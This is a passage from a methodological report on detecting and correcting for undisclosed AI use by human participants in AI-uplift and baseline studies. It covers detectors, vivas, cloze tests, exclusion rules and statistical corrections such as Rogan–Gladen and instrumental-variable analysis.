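Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that text detectors are unsuitable for multiple-choice tasks because an answer of "C" contains no style to measure. The same applies to answers that are numbers, gene names or one-line explanations.

Code offers more material to compare, but much of it reflects the programming language and the project rather than the programmer's style. Automatic formatters remove personal habits such as spacing, and a team's conventions may dictate variable names. Programmers also copy standard solutions from documentation. None of the error rates above were measured on code, so they can't be used to estimate how often a detector would be wrong about a programmer's work. Laboratory work may produce no text except notes in a prescribed format.

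Researchers could ask participants to explain their answers in writing on such tasks, but this would reveal only who wrote the explanation. A participant could get the answer from a chatbot and explain it in their own words.

### Checking whether answers match an AI's

Researchers know every task in advance, so they can generate AI answers and look for participants whose answers match them too closely. For written work, Hao describes a method that compares each essay with a pool of about 200 AI essays on the same question. Long shared passages suggest that the writer started from an AI draft, even if they edited it. Hao says the method has shown promising results in practice but gives no error rates.

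For multiple-choice questions, the simplest check is to count how often a participant agrees with an AI model. But they may agree because both are right. Suppose an expert answers 90% of questions correctly and the model 95%. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on about 86% of questions, and an honest expert has roughly a 4% chance of matching the model on all 20 questions of a short test. If the expert is as accurate as the model, the chance is about 13%. These chances are higher if the expert and the model tend to miss the same questions.

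Shared mistakes are more informative. Suppose the model gets ten four-option questions wrong, and a novice has a 40% chance of getting each one right and otherwise guesses evenly among the wrong options. The novice will match the model's wrong answer on about two of the ten questions, and on seven or more less than 0.1% of the time. But people don't guess evenly, and the same tempting wrong answer can fool both people and models. If the chance of a match on each question is 40% instead of 20%, the novice will match on seven or more about 5% of the time. The team therefore needs to test supervised participants to learn how often honest people make the same mistakes as the model.

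Zhang, Pang and colleagues (not the team behind the biology study of novices) developed a more refined method that does not require the correct answers. It measures whether a participant agrees with other people in ways that the AI's answers can't explain.

Take a set of questions to which the AI model answers "yes", and suppose people working honestly say "yes" to 70% of them.

- An honest participant might agree with a colleague 85% of the time on the same question. If the two answers come from different questions in the set, they match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The participant's score is the difference, 27 points.
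- A participant who copies the model always says "yes". This agrees with the colleague's answer 70% of the time, whether the two answers come from the same question or from different ones. The score is zero.

The researchers tested the method on real ratings of offensive comments and chatbot answers, replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some of the cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some mostly gave the most common answer. The method ranked a randomly chosen cheat as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real worker 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. Measuring only how often workers agreed with each other did so 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

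These workers rated an average of 73 comments or about 180 pairs of chatbot answers, far more questions than most participants in a capability study answer. The simulated cheats who used AI also copied it on every question, whereas a real participant might do so only when stuck. The method works best if the researchers use the same model as the cheats. If they don't know which model the cheats used, they can calculate the score with several models and use the lowest.

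Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed their method for tasks where human judgement is the standard, and they warn that it could fail if AI greatly outperforms people. A shared-mistakes check has a similar problem, since a model that gets 98 of 100 questions right leaves only two mistakes to compare. Both checks should be more useful on hard tests. In the biology study of novices, the AI arm averaged about 17% accuracy, so anyone who secretly copied a model would probably have copied many wrong answers.

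### Comparing flag rates between arms

A team can also use a detector to check an entire arm without judging any individual. Contractor and Reyes (2026) did this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a study of 211 students at Middlebury College. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic and write an essay. One arm could use AI and the other could not. About a week later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI or any other help.

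In the first session, Pangram flagged 12.8% of the control arm's text and about 25% of the treatment arm's, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. In the second session, the difference was zero. The two groups therefore seem to write alike when neither has AI, so the earlier gap most likely came from AI use.

The 12.8% is harder to interpret. Contractor and Reyes suggest that it reflects some mixture of hidden AI use, false positives and students whose natural style resembles AI text. Simple algebra shows how much depends on the mixture. Let f be the share of text that the detector would flag if nobody used AI, and t the share of the treatment arm that used it, which was about 68%. If hidden users in the control arm used AI in the same way as the treatment arm, then the share of hidden users is

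c = t × (control flag rate − f) / (treatment flag rate − f)

| Text flagged if nobody used AI (f) | Implied share of control arm using AI (c) |
|---|---|
| 12.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 0% | 35% |

The flag rates alone are therefore compatible with anything from no hidden AI use to use by a third of the control arm. Other evidence favours the lower end. Two supervisors watched each room, students put their phones away, and Contractor and Reyes report almost no AI use in the control arm. If hidden use was that rare, Pangram flags far more of these students' honest writing than the near-zero false-positive rates in other tests suggest. But those tests used human writing from before ChatGPT, and people who read a lot of AI text may have begun to write like it. Karr and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15% of those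 from 2023 to 2025, some of which may have involved AI.

A second session without AI can help settle the question, because the control arm's flag rate in that session directly estimates f. If the rate is still about 13%, there was probably little hidden use in the first session. If it drops to nearly zero, most of the first session's flags probably came from hidden use, which is a serious problem for the study. The two tasks need to be similar, since a detector may flag another kind of writing at a different rate.

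Even with a correct estimate of f, c would be very uncertain in a study of this size. Its calculation depends on the 12.3-point gap, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 23 points.

Flag rates also miss some of the AI use that matters most. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to group the treatment arm's AI users by how they had used AI. Pangram flagged 54% of the text by those who mainly had AI do the work, but only 21% of the text by those who mainly used it for help, such as explanations, which is not much above the control arm's 12.8%. Yet the second group gained at least as much as the first on the knowledge test straight afterwards (0.44 standard deviations against 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance). A control participant who asked a chatbot to explain the topic could therefore improve their score considerably and hardly change the flag rate.

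Before relying on such a comparison, a team should check that its detector's estimate rises with the amount of AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes a test in which three free detectors estimated how much of a collection of academic writing was AI-generated. One estimated nearly all of it and another a small part, whatever the true share. Either of these two would find no difference between two arms even if participants in one had used AI for everything. A team could detect this fault by including batches known to contain 0%, 10% and 25% AI text.

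The comparison is cheap to run. Jabarian and Imas put the average fee at two to six cents per passage, depending on the detector. Participants need to agree in advance to let an outside company process their writing. The team should remove names, submit both arms in random order on the same day, and record the detector's version, because companies can update their products without notice. If someone outside the team runs the detector and reports only the average for each arm, the researchers can't act on individual scores.

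A human baseline study has no treatment arm to compare with. The closest equivalent is to have some participants do one task at home and a similar one under supervision, randomly assigning which task they do where. If the detector flags 20% of the text written at home and 3% of the supervised text, some participants probably used AI at home, even if nobody can tell which ones.

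## Questioning participants about their work

A viva can show how much a participant understands, which style comparisons and detectors can't, and it can be used for the many tasks that produce too little text for those methods. It relies on the idea that people who did the work know things the finished product doesn't contain. They should be able to explain their choices, remember what they tried and abandoned, and adapt the result when a condition changes.

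*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) describes short code interviews at Purdue University. If students can't explain their solution, describe where they got stuck, or reproduce key parts of it, Dickey takes this as a strong sign that the work may not be entirely theirs. This view is based on seven semesters of teaching, without a measured error rate.

In an expert baseline, a participant's ability to explain finished work is weak evidence that they did it without AI, because software engineers regularly explain code that other people wrote. Questions about failed attempts should reveal more, since a chatbot's answer usually leaves them out. Participants can invent failed attempts, but examiners can check their accounts against a typing log or screen recording.

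### Everyone, a random sample or only suspects

Universities often use vivas (oral exams) to investigate students suspected of misconduct. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reviewed 55 university policies on AI and found that 21 mention checking work orally or through evidence of how students produced it. King's College London and University College London both use vivas to investigate authorship. Sotheby's Institute's *Viva Voce for Suspected Academic Malpractice* (2023) allows staff to hold a viva when a marker strongly suspects malpractice but can't find textual evidence.

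A research team can also question everyone or a random sample. To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose six of 60 control participants used AI, and a viva has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose also that the team picks suspects by another method, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and that the two methods' errors are independent.

| Who has a viva | Number of vivas | AI users who fail | Honest people who fail | Share of failures who used AI |
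|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 40% |
| A random third | 20 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Suspects only | about 6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 87% |

Failing the questioning is the most reliable evidence of AI use when only suspects are questioned, but this approach misses 70% of the AI users. It also risks excluding the strongest honest participants if fast or good work arouses suspicion. Random selection avoids this risk but leaves most AI users in the data, so it is better for estimating how common AI use is than for removing AI users.

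A viva for every participant should deter AI use most, because nobody can avoid it. Vivas for a random sample should deter it less, and vivas for suspects should deter only people who expect to look suspicious. No study seems to have measured these effects. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, the writers who expected a software check relied on their chatbot about as much as the others, but all of them were allowed to use it.

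Announcing a viva also has drawbacks. It gives AI users a reason to study the AI's output, and honest participants may stop to take notes, which would make a timed baseline too slow. In an uplift study, both arms should get the same announcement.

Most studies can spare the staff time to question every participant. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a course in which staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams. This took about 180 staff hours, or 1.7 times the total exam time. At that ratio, one examiner would need about 17 hours to give 60 participants a ten-minute oral exam each.

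### What trials of oral exams have measured

No published study seems to have measured the sensitivity and specificity of a viva on work of known authorship. University investigations don't provide these figures either. TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), the Australian regulator's guide for investigators, notes that published data on these investigations are rare. Universities also rarely learn how many of the students they cleared had cheated.

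Interest in oral exams is growing anyway. A small but increasing number of American universities run workshops on them for staff, according to Fortune (2026). Some courses use interactive oral assessment, a conversation set in a realistic professional situation. Researchers studying this format tend to ask students for their opinions. In *Interactive oral assessment*, for example, Droulers, Krautloher and Shaeri (2025) surveyed 290 students to examine whether it can support learning as well as grading. Such surveys can't show how many students who cheated on their work would pass an oral exam about it.

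Sarne and colleagues ran one of the largest recent trials, in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. An AI examiner questioned 247 students about programs they had submitted, in 546 sittings over three exercises. Each student had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their code, which stayed visible on the screen. The system scored understanding separately from authorship, so a student who defended a bad decision with convincing detail could get a low mark and still count as the likely author.

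The system recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of 461 usable sittings, or about 4%. In one of these, a student couldn't explain a command in their own script, then asked for another question because they hadn't written that line. Another student's code showed strong signs of being machine-generated, but the student explained it well enough for the system to accept them as the author. Nobody checked these judgements against known cases, and the course allowed AI use, so the 4% isn't a cheating rate.

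The scores for understanding barely correlated with code quality (−0.07) but correlated moderately with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). This is encouraging for a course exam but a concern for detecting AI use, because honest participants who are weaker or less articulate will probably score lower too.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, had an AI agent hold spoken exams with 36 and then 37 students at New York University. They had noticed that many students who submitted thoughtful project work couldn't explain a single decision in it. The exams covered the project and a case study, and three language models graded the transcripts. The study didn't test whether the grades could distinguish students who had done their own work from those who hadn't.

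It does show how much graders can disagree about the same conversation. In the first group, the three models gave identical scores on only 29% of the items in the marking scheme. After reading one another's reasoning, they agreed on 74%, but by then their judgements were no longer independent.

Human examiners add another source of variation, because they also decide what to ask. *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* (Brownlie, 2026) describes research on oral exams in Norwegian secondary schools, where the discussion after a student's presentation lasted from seven to 23 minutes. The same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite reviews which found that oral marks become more reliable when examiners share a marking scheme and fixed criteria.

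AI examiners would be cheap, costing no more than $1.37 per sitting in the Israeli trial, but they can question people poorly. The New York agent asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, though a software check later cut this to 11%. It also interrupted students who had paused to think. With 60 participants, the savings are too small to justify these risks.

### Written tests of authorship

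Researchers have come closer to measuring error rates with written tests. Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý (2025), in *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models*, removed ten words from each of 23 people's theses or essays and asked people to fill the gaps. A language model helped to choose words that fit the context but were hard to guess. People filled 84% of the gaps correctly in their own documents and 27% in documents written by others.

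Foltýnek and colleagues treated every answer as independent and calculated that the test would catch about 89% of non-authors if one person in ten wasn't the author. Their figures imply that it would wrongly flag about 0.2% of authors. These rates are modelled, and the non-authors had no reason to study the document they were working on.

An AI user might instead study the chatbot's text until they can fill 60% of the gaps. Under the same assumptions, and with four or fewer correct answers still counting as a fail, the test would catch only 17% of these users. It would also wrongly fail 17% of honest authors if they had forgotten so much that they too could fill only 60% of the gaps.

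A trial of quizzing software found signs of both problems. Quesnel and Stoesz (2025), in *How well do students know their writing?*, tested the software on 24 computer science students in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Each student took a short quiz on an eight-page paper they had submitted, and had to recognise their own sentences and restore missing words. Nine of the 23 students with reported scores fell below the 75% pass mark. Nobody knew whether any of them had cheated, but if all 23 were honest, the quiz's specificity (the share of honest students who passed) was only 61%.

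Students who remembered more of a short passage about a bank robbery tended to score higher, but scores showed no clear relationship with other warning signs of cheating. In later laboratory experiments, the same team had some people submit text written by another person or an AI. Preliminary results suggest that those who studied the text first often scored high enough to pass as its author.

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides indirect evidence about memory. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, some of them with ChatGPT. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had more trouble recalling their own writing and felt the least ownership of it. The work is a preprint, and only 18 people took part in the last session (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026).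 *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more conservative reading.

Even if the memory result holds, it is a difference between groups and can't show how often an examiner would be wrong about one person. The ChatGPT users also had permission to use it, so they had no reason to memorise anything to hide that use. Asking people to quote themselves is also a poor test because, as Quesnel and Stoesz point out, memory for exact wording fades faster than memory for meaning. A viva should ask about ideas and decisions instead.

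### How AI users pass

Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that rehearsed answers break down after one or two follow-up questions, unless the student has practised enough to learn the material. They didn't test this, and Brownlie thinks students could use AI to rehearse convincing answers. A participant in a remote viva might not need to rehearse, because a second AI system could feed them answers through an earpiece. Ipeirotis and Rizakos know of no complete defence against this. Holding the viva in person, with phones and earpieces put away, removes most of the opportunity.

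Partial AI use is harder to catch because most of what the participant says is true. If one of a participant's ten main decisions came from a chatbot, a viva that covers three at random has only a 30% chance of including it. The examiner should therefore ask about the hardest step and any point where the log shows sudden progress.

### Why honest participants fail

Some people can do a task without being able to explain it. Sarne and colleagues cite a study from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain their own code. A novice in an uplift study may likewise have achieved a real success by trial and error.

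Nerves also affect the answers. In the New York trial, 83% of the first group's survey respondents and 63% of the second's found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. One international student said the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Participants in a long study may also be exhausted, or be asked about a decision they made six weeks earlier.

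Researchers can reduce these errors by letting participants see their work and notes, choose the language of the interview, and type their answers if they prefer. After a 13-hour task, it is probably better to question participants the next morning than the same evening. Seeing the work also helps an AI user improvise answers, so it makes sense to ask about dead ends before putting the work on the screen.

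### What a pass shows about skill

A student who used AI and then learned the material well enough to defend it has partly met the aim of a university course. An instructor quoted in *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) valued an AI-run viva because students had to understand their written critique "whether or not AI was used". In a human baseline study, the same behavior is a problem, because understanding an answer doesn't show that the participant could have found it without AI.

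Undisclosed AI use distorts only the completion time if the participant would have succeeded without it. If AI taught them how to do the task, the success rate is wrong too, however well they can explain the task afterwards.

A skill check tests ability more directly by having participants redo part of the task, or a changed version of it, under supervision and without AI. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, raises the idea of having students modify their own homework live in an oral exam. Changing the task is better than repeating it, because a participant who has read a chatbot's solution may be able to reproduce it from memory.

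A single check is still modest evidence. Suppose 80% of unaided participants can make a certain change to their program in ten minutes, but only 40% of AI users can. If 10% of participants used AI, failing the check raises the probability that a participant used it from 10% to 25%, and passing lowers it to about 5%.

For a timed baseline, the team can also compare speeds. If a participant finished one component in 20 minutes at home but needs 90 minutes for a similar one under supervision, the team has reason to ask why, since practice should have made them faster. An unfamiliar computer or the presence of an observer may account for the difference, so the team needs to know how much supervision slows honest participants.

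### A ten-minute viva

Before each viva, a colleague who can see the process record chooses the questions. The examiners see only the submission and these questions. The colleague should drop any that a person could answer from the task instructions alone, as the staff in the Israeli trial did when they reviewed the system's topics.

In the first minute, the examiner explains that everyone has this conversation and that forgetting details is normal. The examiner then spends eight minutes on four questions adapted to the participant's work.

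| Minutes | Coding task | Biology-planning task | Writing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: dead end | What did you try that didn't work, and how did you notice? | Which earlier version of the plan did you drop, and why? | What did you cut or rewrite, and what was wrong with it? |
| 3–5: process | How did you get from the instructions to the first version that ran? | Which part of the plan did you settle first, and what followed from it? | How did the argument take shape? |
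| 5–7: choice | Why did you store the results this way? What would a simpler way have cost? | Why did you choose this control? What couldn't you conclude without it? | Why did you use this example and not the obvious one? |
| 7–9: change | The input no longer fits in memory. Which part would you change first? | You lose half the samples in week two. What can you still find out? | A reader rejects your second point. How would you reply in two sentences? |

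The work goes on the screen after the first question. The examiner asks one follow-up per question, repeats questions word for word if asked, and allows 30 seconds of silence before speaking. In the last minute, the participant can correct or add anything.

Examiners shouldn't know which arm a participant is in or whether another method has flagged them, so participants shouldn't tell them which tools they used. TEQSA's interview template includes direct questions about websites, software and help from other people, but in a study someone else should ask these in a separate conversation, along with the amnesty question. Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by recording each examiner's guess about the participant's arm.

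Two examiners score every answer separately before discussing it. The scale for understanding is a shorter version of the one Sarne and colleagues used.

| Score | Understanding | First-hand detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explains what this part does and why | Adds details that aren't in the finished work |
| 1 | Describes it without explaining why | Mentions only what anyone could see in the finished work |
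| 0 | Can't explain it, or contradicts it | Can't describe doing it, or contradicts the earlier account |

Each column gives a total out of eight, and the team should keep the two totals separate. Someone who scores three for understanding and seven for detail probably wrote the answer without fully understanding it. Someone who scores eight for understanding and two for detail may have studied an answer that a chatbot wrote. The colleague with the process record then checks the details against it and lowers the detail score if they don't match. The sheet should also have space to note nerves, language difficulties, tiredness and the number of days since the task.

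The team should test this procedure on planted cases before the study. It might recruit 40 people like the intended participants and randomly assign half to work unaided under supervision. The other half would use AI, some for the whole task and some only for the hardest step. The AI users would then get half an hour to study the result, and a bonus if they convinced the examiners that they had worked alone. Without that preparation, the trial would overstate how well the viva detects AI use.

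The results give only a rough estimate of which detail score best separates the two groups. Even if none of the 20 unaided people fails, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 14%. At that rate, seven or eight people in a control arm of 55 would wrongly fail if all of them were honest.

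## Deciding whom to exclude, correcting the estimate and reporting it

After using logs, readers and vivas, a research team will have a list of participants suspected of using AI. It is usually better to keep everyone in the main analysis, estimate how many participants used AI, and adjust the result for that number. Excluding everyone on the list would remove some honest people and leave in some who used AI.

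### How many flags are right

Suppose 20 of 200 control participants used AI, and the team's detection method has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%. The method flags 12 of the 20 users and about seven (4%) of the 180 honest participants. Of the roughly 19 people flagged, 12 used AI, a positive predictive value of about 63%. If the team excludes all 19, eight of the remaining 181 participants (4.4%) will be AI users.

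For a base rate b, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies it to other numbers of users, with the same error rates.

| AI users among 200 participants | Users flagged | Honest people flagged | Positive predictive value | Share of users among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 32% | 1.3% |
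| 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 63% | 4.4% |
| 40 | 24 | 6.4 | 79% | 9.4% |
| 60 | 36 | 5.6 | 87% | 15.2% |

With only six users, about two in three flags are false, and contamination was 3% before exclusion. With 60 users, most flags are correct, but too many users remain after exclusion. Exclusion could bring a team below the 11% tolerance from the earlier planning example only if the original contamination rate was under about 23%.

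### Measuring the error rates with planted cases

Published error rates vary so much between tasks that a team needs to measure its own. Suppose it plants 50 assisted and 200 unassisted cases among the real submissions and puts everything through the same procedure. If the method flags 30 of the assisted cases and eight of the unassisted ones, its estimated sensitivity is 60% and its estimated specificity is 96%. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, and the true specificity anywhere from 92% to 98%. At a specificity of 92%, the positive predictive value in the first example would be about 45% instead of 63%.

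The error rates have to describe the same unit as the flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, measured how many types of fault a check caught, but its correction depends on how many individual faulty turns the check caught. It therefore presents the correction only as a rough illustration. In a human study, the likely mistake is to confuse sessions with participants. If a log wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions, and the errors are independent, it would flag about a third of honest participants at least once over the 39 sessions of the laboratory virus trial.

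### When two methods flag the same person

A flag from the method above is 15 times as common among AI users as among honest people (60% against 4%). Suppose a second method has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, so its flags are ten times as common among users. Multiplying the two ratios is justified only if the methods' flags are independent of each other, both among users and among honest people. A double flag would then be 150 times as common among users, and at a base rate of 10%, a person with two flags would be 94% likely to have used AI.

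The multiplication is valid only if the methods' errors are independent. Two methods that both treat formal prose as a sign of AI use will tend to flag the same honest people. Suppose that, among the people the first method flags, the second also flags 60% of the users and half of the honest people. Among 1,000 participants, 100 of them users, both methods then flag 36 users and 18 honest people. A person flagged by both is only 67% likely to have used AI, compared with 63% for everyone the first method flags.

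The safest approach is to treat the combination as a single method and count how often planted cases receive both flags. The result is still only a rough estimate. If four of 200 unassisted cases receive both flags, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. Combining methods that use different evidence, such as a paste log and a viva, should help more than combining two judgements of writing style.

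### Writing exclusion rules in advance

Researchers who choose exclusions after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, choose the ones that suit them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining violations with examples before the study, stating which ones lead to exclusion, and having people review the cases blind. For an uplift study or a human baseline, the rules could be:

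- **Direct evidence.** Exclude a participant from the secondary analyses if they admit using AI on a study task, or if a recording or log clearly shows it.
- **Indirect evidence.** Never exclude anyone solely because of a detector score, a reader's suspicion or a poor viva. Use these flags to estimate how common AI use was.
- **Missing records.** Report them separately, and calculate the result both with and without these participants.
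- **Partial use.** Decide beforehand whether using AI on one task removes that task or all of the participant's work.

In a timed baseline, the team can also keep the part of an attempt that came before any AI use. If a recording shows that someone first opened a chatbot after four hours, the team can record the attempt as unfinished at four hours. But the usual statistical methods for unfinished attempts assume that people who stop would have progressed like those who continue. Participants who turn to AI because they are stuck would probably have needed longer, so the estimated time may still be too short.

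To keep the review blind, someone outside it should remove names, scores, study arms and any log of the study's own AI tool from each file. Two reviewers then decide separately whether the evidence meets the written definition of forbidden use, and a third person settles disagreements. Reviewers can't be completely blind if the evidence is that a participant finished unusually fast, which is another reason not to exclude participants for speed alone.

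Psychologists have debated a similar question about outliers, or extreme results. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2022) shows that removing outliers separately within each experimental condition greatly increases the risk of finding an effect that isn't there. Karch replies in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* that even blind removal biases estimates if the groups differ. Another reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, argues that removal within conditions can be right if a common threshold would make selection bias worse.

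In an uplift study, AI use is a violation only in the control arm, so excluding people for it removes participants only from that arm. Blind review stops the researchers from favouring a particular result when they decide whom to exclude, but it can't keep the two arms comparable after those exclusions.

### How exclusion can add bias

In the earlier example, 20% of people succeed without AI and 50% with it, so the true uplift is 30 points. If 20 of the 200 control participants use AI, the uncorrected estimate is 27 points. If the people wrongly flagged are typical participants, excluding all 19 flagged people raises the estimate to about 29. But if good work looks suspicious and everyone wrongly flagged is an honest person who succeeded, excluding the 19 lowers the control arm's success rate to 18% and raises the estimate to 32.

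With only six users, such exclusions would do more harm than the AI use. The estimate would be 29 points with nobody excluded and 33 after the exclusions.

Excluding people who used AI can bias the estimate even if the team identifies them perfectly, because they may differ from the other participants in ability or motivation. The table shows what happens if the team correctly identifies and excludes all 20 users.

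| Who the 20 users are | Estimate with nobody excluded | Estimate with all users excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mix of participants | 27 points | 30 points |
| People who would have failed unaided | 26 points | 28 points |
| People who would have succeeded anyway | 30 points | 39 points |

In the last case, AI use did not distort the success rate, but excluding the participants who used AI removes half of the people who would have succeeded unaided. The treatment arm still includes people like them, so the comparison is no longer fair.

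### Estimating AI use without naming anyone

A team can estimate how many participants used AI without deciding who they were. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The flag rate is a mixture of users whom the method catches and honest people whom it wrongly flags:

flag rate = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

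Solving for the base rate gives

b = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, the expected flag rate is 19.2 out of 200, or 9.6%. The estimate is therefore (0.096 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.056 / 0.56 = 10%, which matches the true rate.

AI researchers use the same formula to correct the judgements of language models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. On 164 test pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these error rates to correct its judgements of 65,704 pairs, including pairs that matched one human reviewer's item with another's, although the test set had no such pairs. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". A team that relies on planted cases similarly assumes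 that real AI users are as easy to catch as planted ones.

The error rates are uncertain, and the estimate can change considerably depending on which values are used. The table keeps the flag rate at 9.6% and varies the error rates within the ranges consistent with the results from the planted cases.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 10% |
| 45% | 96% | 14% |
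| 74% | 96% | 8% |
| 60% | 98% | 13% |
| 60% | 92% | 3% |

The flag rate also varies by chance. With all three sources of error included, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives a medical example in which 1.5% of people tested positive. Allowing for the test's errors widened the interval around that figure from 1.1–2.0% to 0.2–3.5%.

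Specificity matters most when few people use AI. In the running example, an error of one percentage point in specificity shifts the estimate by about 1.6 points, whereas the same error in sensitivity shifts it by less than 0.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide test cases that makes the interval as narrow as possible. At the error rates used here, the best division of 250 planted cases is roughly 195 unassisted and 55 assisted. That many cases is realistic for short written answers but not for tasks that take a day each, so teams with long tasks will have to accept wider intervals.

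If a method flags fewer people than its false positive rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. In the running example, a flag rate of 3% would give −2%. The team can report this as zero, but should still give the upper end of the interval, since the low flag rate may be due to chance. The formula also doesn't help if a method flags nobody. In *Catching One in Five*, an automated check flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 faults, and the study notes that no correction could have recovered them.

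### Correcting the uplift

Once a team knows how much AI each arm used, it can correct the result by dividing:

corrected uplift = measured difference / difference in AI use between the arms

If everyone in the treatment arm used AI and 10% of the control arm did, the difference in use is 90 percentage points, and dividing the measured difference of 27 points by 0.9 gives the true uplift of 30 points. Some people in the treatment arm may also not use the AI they are given. If only 90% of them used it, that arm's success rate would be 47%, the measured difference 24 points and the difference in use 80 points. Dividing 24 by 0.8 again gives an uplift of 30 points.

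The study's own logs are the best source for the treatment arm's AI use. A team without logs could compare the two arms' flag rates instead. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, shows that false positives cancel out when researchers subtract one group's flag rate from another's, provided the method has the same error rates in both. The difference in AI use is then the difference in flag rates divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). But error rates may well differ between the arms of an uplift study, because only control participants have a reason to hide their AI use. The result is also almost meaningless if the method is barely better than guessing, because the divisor is then close to zero.

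Dividing by the difference in use is the simplest form of instrumental-variable analysis, which uses random assignment to separate the effect of a treatment from differences between the people who take it. Cook, MacLennan and colleagues (2018), in *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome*, set out the assumptions. For an uplift study, they mean that

- the researchers assigned people to arms at random
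- the assignment changed how many people used AI
- the assignment affected results only by changing AI use
- nobody would use AI only if it were forbidden.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet. Compensatory rivalry and demoralisation break it because they change how hard control participants work. The assumption also fails if hidden users benefit less from AI than the treatment arm does. If they gain only half as much, the measured difference is 28.5 points, and dividing by 0.9 overcorrects to nearly 32.

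The corrected figure is the uplift among people who follow the rule they are given, which may differ from the uplift for everyone. In the three cases in the exclusion table, the division gives 30, 29 and 33 points, and perfect exclusion gives 30, 28 and 39. The division is therefore at least as close to the true 30 in every case, and it doesn't require the team to identify any users.

The team should also show how the corrected uplift changes with the estimated rate of AI use. It would be 27 points at a rate of 1% and 33 points at 19%, the ends of the interval above. The team can make a more cautious calculation by assuming only that at most 20 control participants used AI and that AI never made anyone fail. Of the 200 control participants, 46 succeeded, and AI might account for anywhere from none to 20 of those successes. The unaided success rate therefore lies between 13% and 23%, and the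 uplift between 27 and 37 points.

None of these ranges includes random variation, which is often larger. With 200 people in each arm, the uncorrected estimate of 27 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 36. The corrected interval is about 20 to 40, and uncertainty about the rate of AI use adds very little to it. The division widens the interval along with increasing the estimate, so it can't turn a result that might be due to chance into a convincing one.

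Teams should also avoid correcting twice. In the first example, after all 19 flagged people are excluded, only 4.4% of the remaining control arm used AI. Dividing by 0.9 then would correct for people who are no longer in the data.

### Everyone as assigned or only those who complied

An intention-to-treat analysis compares participants by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the rules. *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials* (Angrist, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that non-compliance dilutes intention-to-treat estimates, that selection bias distorts per-protocol estimates, and that instrumental-variable methods can address both problems.

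Cook and colleagues compared the approaches in a trial of eye surgery for a hole in the retina. The trial assigned one group to have a thin membrane removed during surgery and the other to have surgery without this step. Within a month, 6% of the second group had had the membrane removed anyway. By six months, 43% had, some of them in a further operation, much as a study participant might turn to AI after getting stuck. The table gives the risk that the hole was still open, relative to the second group, so numbers below 1 favour removing the membrane.

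| Analysis | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 0.32 (0.18–0.58) | 0.55 (0.17–1.81) |
| Per-protocol | 0.26 (0.14–0.51) | 0.45 (0.13–1.68) |
| Instrumental-variable estimate | 0.26 (0.13–0.53) | 0.31 (0.03–3.84) |
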